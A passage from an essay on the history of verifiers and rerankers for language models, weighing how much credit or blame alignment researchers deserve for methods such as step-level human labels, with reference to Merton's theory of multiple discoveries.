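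Ngo finds Christiano's defence unconvincing. He points out that OpenAI's labellers preferred a model trained with RLHF to a model over a hundred times larger that had learned from examples. But he also reports Beth Barnes's objection that the smaller model had probably overfitted to the labellers' preferences. Translation researchers had the same problem when they scored a system with the metric that had chosen its outputs.

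The history of reranking shows that people with no stated interest in AI safety were already building learned scorers. It cannot show how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT, because rerankers choose among outputs and leave the generator unchanged.

### Which verifiers count as alignment research?

Cobbe and colleagues wanted their 2021 verifier to improve mathematical reasoning without enormous models, and they did not present it as alignment work. They said that solutions in ordinary language are easier for people to interpret, and that colouring each token by its score shows how the verifier reaches its judgement. But they offered these as practical advantages and did not connect them to controlling AI systems.

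A paper may not state all of its authors' motives. At least four of the verifier paper's authors (Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton, Christopher Hesse and Vineet Kosaraju) also worked on WebGPT. Ngo recalls people arguing that WebGPT was alignment research because models that can look things up will be more honest, and he names Hilton as one of the researchers with that motive. Another author, John Schulman, had co-written an early paper on AI safety, although he worked mainly on reinforcement learning.

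The 2021 verifier therefore counts as alignment research if judged by who worked on it, but not if judged by their stated reasons for building it. The 2023 step-level verifier counts by both criteria. Lightman and colleagues argued for it on safety grounds, and one of them, Jan Leike, had earlier proposed a method of scalable oversight.

Credit for OpenAI is not automatically credit for alignment research, because a company can do something first thanks to larger models, more money or better engineers.

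### Having the idea first

Speech researchers were using a second model to choose among complete outputs in 1989, so alignment researchers did not invent the technique. Most of the other ideas in the 2021 verifier also have older forms.

Alignment researchers have a better claim to credit for the use of human judgements about each reasoning step. In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought published an argument for supervising an AI system's process instead of its outcomes. Lightman and colleagues cite it in their argument about safety. That November, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind reported their experiment with human labels for each step. Geoffrey Irving, a member of the DeepMind team, had earlier proposed overseeing AI systems by having them debate each other.

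But in June 2022, between those two publications, Yifei Li and colleagues at Peking University and Microsoft described a verifier that checked each step separately. They used a program to label the steps, and their aim was to answer more questions correctly.

| Date | Work | Contribution | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Shen and colleagues | ranker for equations | accuracy |
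| October 2021 | Cobbe and colleagues | verifier for written solutions | accuracy |
| April 2022 | Stuhlmüller and Byun | argument for supervising process | safety |
| June 2022 | Li and colleagues | step-level verifier with automatic labels | accuracy |
| November 2022 | Uesato and colleagues | step-level verifier with human labels | accuracy and sound reasoning |
| May 2023 | Lightman and colleagues | step-level verifier with about 800,000 human labels | accuracy and safety |

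Alignment researchers can take credit for the safety argument and, on present evidence, for using human labels for individual steps. They have a weaker claim to the general idea of scoring solutions step by step, because researchers trying to improve accuracy had it at about the same time.

The 2022 formula for over-optimisation also has no known earlier equivalent. One commenter on Ngo's essay, who studied over-optimisation while on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, no longer endorses the original argument for how the work would help alignment, but is confident that it did not advance capabilities. A new idea may therefore deserve credit for originality but little praise or blame for its effects.

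### Passing the idea on

OpenAI has a stronger claim to having spread the idea. The 1989 papers were of little use to people who worked on language models and never read about speech recognition. Lightman and colleagues, for instance, built on the 2021 verifier rather than on the older rerankers.

OpenAI also published data that other groups could use. Cobbe and colleagues released their 8,500 mathematics problems, which became a standard test for later verifiers and for majority voting. Lightman and colleagues released their step labels, and researchers in 2026 were still comparing new verifiers with a model trained on those labels.

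Shen and colleagues might have spread the idea if OpenAI had not. They planned to release their code, and their system beat the best earlier result on a well-known set of Chinese math problems by 7 points. It is unclear how many language-model researchers would have noticed. OpenAI's version used solutions in ordinary language and was built on GPT-3, which probably helped those researchers see how it applied to their own work.

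People can spread an idea widely whatever their reasons for working on it. Most of the credit for spreading the 2021 verifier goes to researchers who did not say they were doing alignment research, while most of the credit for spreading human step labels goes to researchers who said they were.

### Bringing it about sooner

The best argument against giving alignment research special credit is that Shen and colleagues, at Peking University and Huawei, published an equation ranker a month before OpenAI's verifier appeared. They explained that one small mistake in an equation can make the answer wrong, and that training a model only to write equations does not explicitly teach it to recognise such mistakes. They gave no safety motive. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged that the two approaches had "many fundamental similarities".

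Even if OpenAI had never published its paper, researchers would have had one part of the idea just as soon, namely a language model trained to rank its own solutions to mathematics problems.

The sociologist Robert Merton thought this kind of coincidence was normal. In 1961, he argued that most scientific discoveries are multiples, meaning that several people make them independently or would have if someone else had not published first. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 cases, 179 of which involved two discoverers. Merton thought that once a field's knowledge and methods make a discovery likely, it matters less who makes it.

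However, a large number of multiples does not prove that discoveries are inevitable. In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples at random. On average, 368 apples would go to nobody, 368 to one person and 264 to two or more. Of those 264, 184 would have exactly two pickers, close to the 179 pairs that Merton and Barber found. Multiples can therefore be common even when people miss more than a third of the available discoveries.

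The equation ranker is more direct evidence because it shows that another group discovered this particular idea. The likely delay without OpenAI depends on how often outside groups would have reached the idea. If they did so about once a year, the chance of one publishing in any given month would be 8%. If they did so once a decade, it would be 0.8%. Seeing another group publish in the month before OpenAI favours the faster rate by about ten to one. This comparison is rough because one coincidence is little data and 2021 may have been an unusually favourable year.

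Merton also did not think that multiples made individual scientists unimportant. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 of them, often with different people. In Merton's view, a great scientist does the work of many others and so reaches many discoveries sooner. By the same reasoning, a research group could speed up a field even if others would eventually have made all of the group's discoveries.

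### Three replies to the argument from coincidence

One reply is that useful ideas can go unused for years. N-best reranking was 32 years old when OpenAI trained its verifier, and reranking with neural networks was well established in translation. Between 2018 and 2020, the systems that Shen and colleagues compared with their own raised accuracy on the Chinese problems from 66.7% to 78.4%. They did this mostly by redesigning the generator, for instance to build an equation as a tree, although someone could have added a ranker earlier.

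But by 2021, a general pretrained model with no ranker and no special design for equations scored 80.8% on those problems, better than all the older systems. Cobbe and colleagues also relied on a pretrained model, GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced the year before. A reranker is of little use if the generator rarely produces a correct solution, or if the scorer cannot distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

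Better pretrained models are therefore a plausible reason for the timing, and they did not come from alignment research. As one commenter on Christiano's essay points out, ordinary NLP researchers at Google introduced the transformer, and OpenAI's first generative pretraining of transformers had nothing to do with alignment.

The reinforcement learning that produced later reasoning models was similarly delayed. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* explains that the key ideas existed before the models that made this training popular, and cites evidence that it only became practical with base models from about 2024 onward.

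The second reply is that the equation ranker and the verifier did different jobs. Every problem that Shen and colleagues used had one unknown and a single equation as its solution. They replaced the numbers with placeholders, so the ranker might score an expression such as "NUM0 * NUM1 / NUM2". The verifier had to evaluate several sentences of explanation. Cobbe and colleagues listed this as a main difference from the earlier system. They also listed their use of separate networks for generating and judging solutions, and their evidence that verifiers made better use of additional data.

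This is a good reason not to treat the two papers as the same discovery. Both groups trained a model to choose among its own solutions, but only OpenAI trained one to judge an argument in ordinary language in 2021. Two discoveries look more alike the more loosely they are described, a difficulty Merton's critics have also raised with lists of multiple discoveries.

OpenAI deserves credit for the difference, but it is weak evidence for crediting alignment research. Cobbe and colleagues chose ordinary language mainly because it was a richer and more general format, which would also have been a reason for people interested only in performance to choose it.

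The third reply is right that speech and translation researchers had no general model that could judge an arbitrary solution, which explains why they could not have built today's verifiers in the 1990s. But the 2021 verifier was not a general judge either, since it was trained to judge only solutions to school problems.

The 2023 step-level verifier came closer. Although it was trained on competition mathematics, it also beat majority voting on recent school exam questions in chemistry (80.0% against 71.7%) and physics (86.7% against 82.2%). There were only 60 chemistry questions and 45 physics questions, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

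Together, the replies show that OpenAI's paper added something the equation ranker lacked, but not whether the addition required a safety motive or how long someone else would have taken to make it.

The case that alignment research sped up progress is stronger for human labels on individual reasoning steps. Alignment researchers published the argument for these labels and ran the largest experiment with them. People interested only in accuracy had less reason to pay for them, because a program could label final answers for free, and Li and colleagues had shown that a program could label steps too.

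### Making it work at scale

Step labels showed no clear advantage in Uesato and colleagues' small experiment, but they showed one once Lightman and colleagues collected far more of them. Getting that many usable labels took a lot of organisation.

At first, the researchers showed labellers several possible next steps at each point in a solution. If every suggestion was bad, the labeller could write a better one. Many of the suggestions were repetitive, and labellers spent much of their time on long solutions that made little progress. The researchers then switched to showing complete solutions, and the first method supplied only about 5% of the final data.

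To qualify for the main phase, each labeller had to answer 30 test questions and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. The researchers included more test questions during the work and removed labellers whose quality fell too far. They collected the main data in ten rounds, retraining the verifier between rounds. They gathered almost 1.1 million labels and discarded about a quarter of them.

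This is the clearest case for crediting alignment research. The researchers had stated a safety motive, and they turned an inconclusive small experiment into a method that worked. But they also had a version of GPT-4 to start from and OpenAI's money for labels, so not all the credit belongs to the motive.

Pachocki would probably give most of the credit to computing power. He sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made in the course of scaling, and notes that important ones tend to come from groups with access to large computers. Some of the history of reranking fits this view, since rerankers for speech improved a great deal once large pretrained networks were available. But the right check could matter more than the size of the machine. In 1990, a simple check-digit formula raised the accuracy of recognised card numbers from 84% to 98%.

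### Applying the same standard to blame

If other people would soon have built verifiers anyway, alignment researchers deserve less praise for building them and less blame for the verifiers' effects on capabilities. It would be inconsistent to credit these researchers with producing a valuable method years early while claiming that its capability gains would have come just as soon without them.

Christiano's critics made a similar point about RLHF. One argued that if other people would have developed it anyway, his work had no net effect, and that if they would not have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His position is consistent only if the time gained helped alignment more than it helped capabilities, and the history of reranking does not show whether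 it did.

Ngo has a good answer to people who excuse their work by saying that someone else would have done it. He points out that the other people most likely to build something like ChatGPT were also researchers who said they cared about alignment, and who used the same excuse. If they had all held back, the technology might have come later.

This answer does not work for the basic verifier. The other people who worked on it were at Peking University and Huawei and gave no sign of belonging to the alignment community. Translation researchers at Facebook had also published a similar reranker in August 2021. If everyone who cared about alignment had refused to work on verifiers, the method would still have existed by that autumn.

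The answer is stronger for human step labels. The people who argued and paid for them in 2022 and 2023 mostly had links to alignment research, so the "someone else" might well have been another alignment researcher. Critics can therefore hold the field partly responsible for any effect the labels had on capabilities. That effect may have been small at OpenAI, because the company has tried not to supervise the reasoning of its later models. If so, the labels also did less for safety than Lightman and colleagues had hoped.

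Some alignment researchers have argued that it is safer to use up overhangs early. An overhang is a stock of unused resources or ideas that could cause a sudden jump in progress once something else makes them useful. Reranking does look like an overhang, since language-model researchers adopted the old idea within about two years of getting strong pretrained models. This suggests that withholding a simple selection method would not have delayed its use for long. It does not show that using reranking earlier made later progress slower or safer, and Ngo argues that earlier progress usually just leaves more time for further progress.

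Ngo's prediction about grading hard-to-check work also has a precedent in quality estimation, which was useful to professional translators. A good grader is commercially useful whatever its makers intended, which supports his view that research on grading will advance capabilities. But it also gives companies their own reasons to pay for that research.

Published papers leave out people who had an idea and kept it to themselves. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, commented that in early 2023 his group had discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to work through a problem. The group published none of them, and he says researchers get almost no credit for steps they decide not to take. The same may have happened with verifiers. If so, other people were closer to the idea than the published record suggests, and some alignment researchers deserve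 credit for not publishing it.
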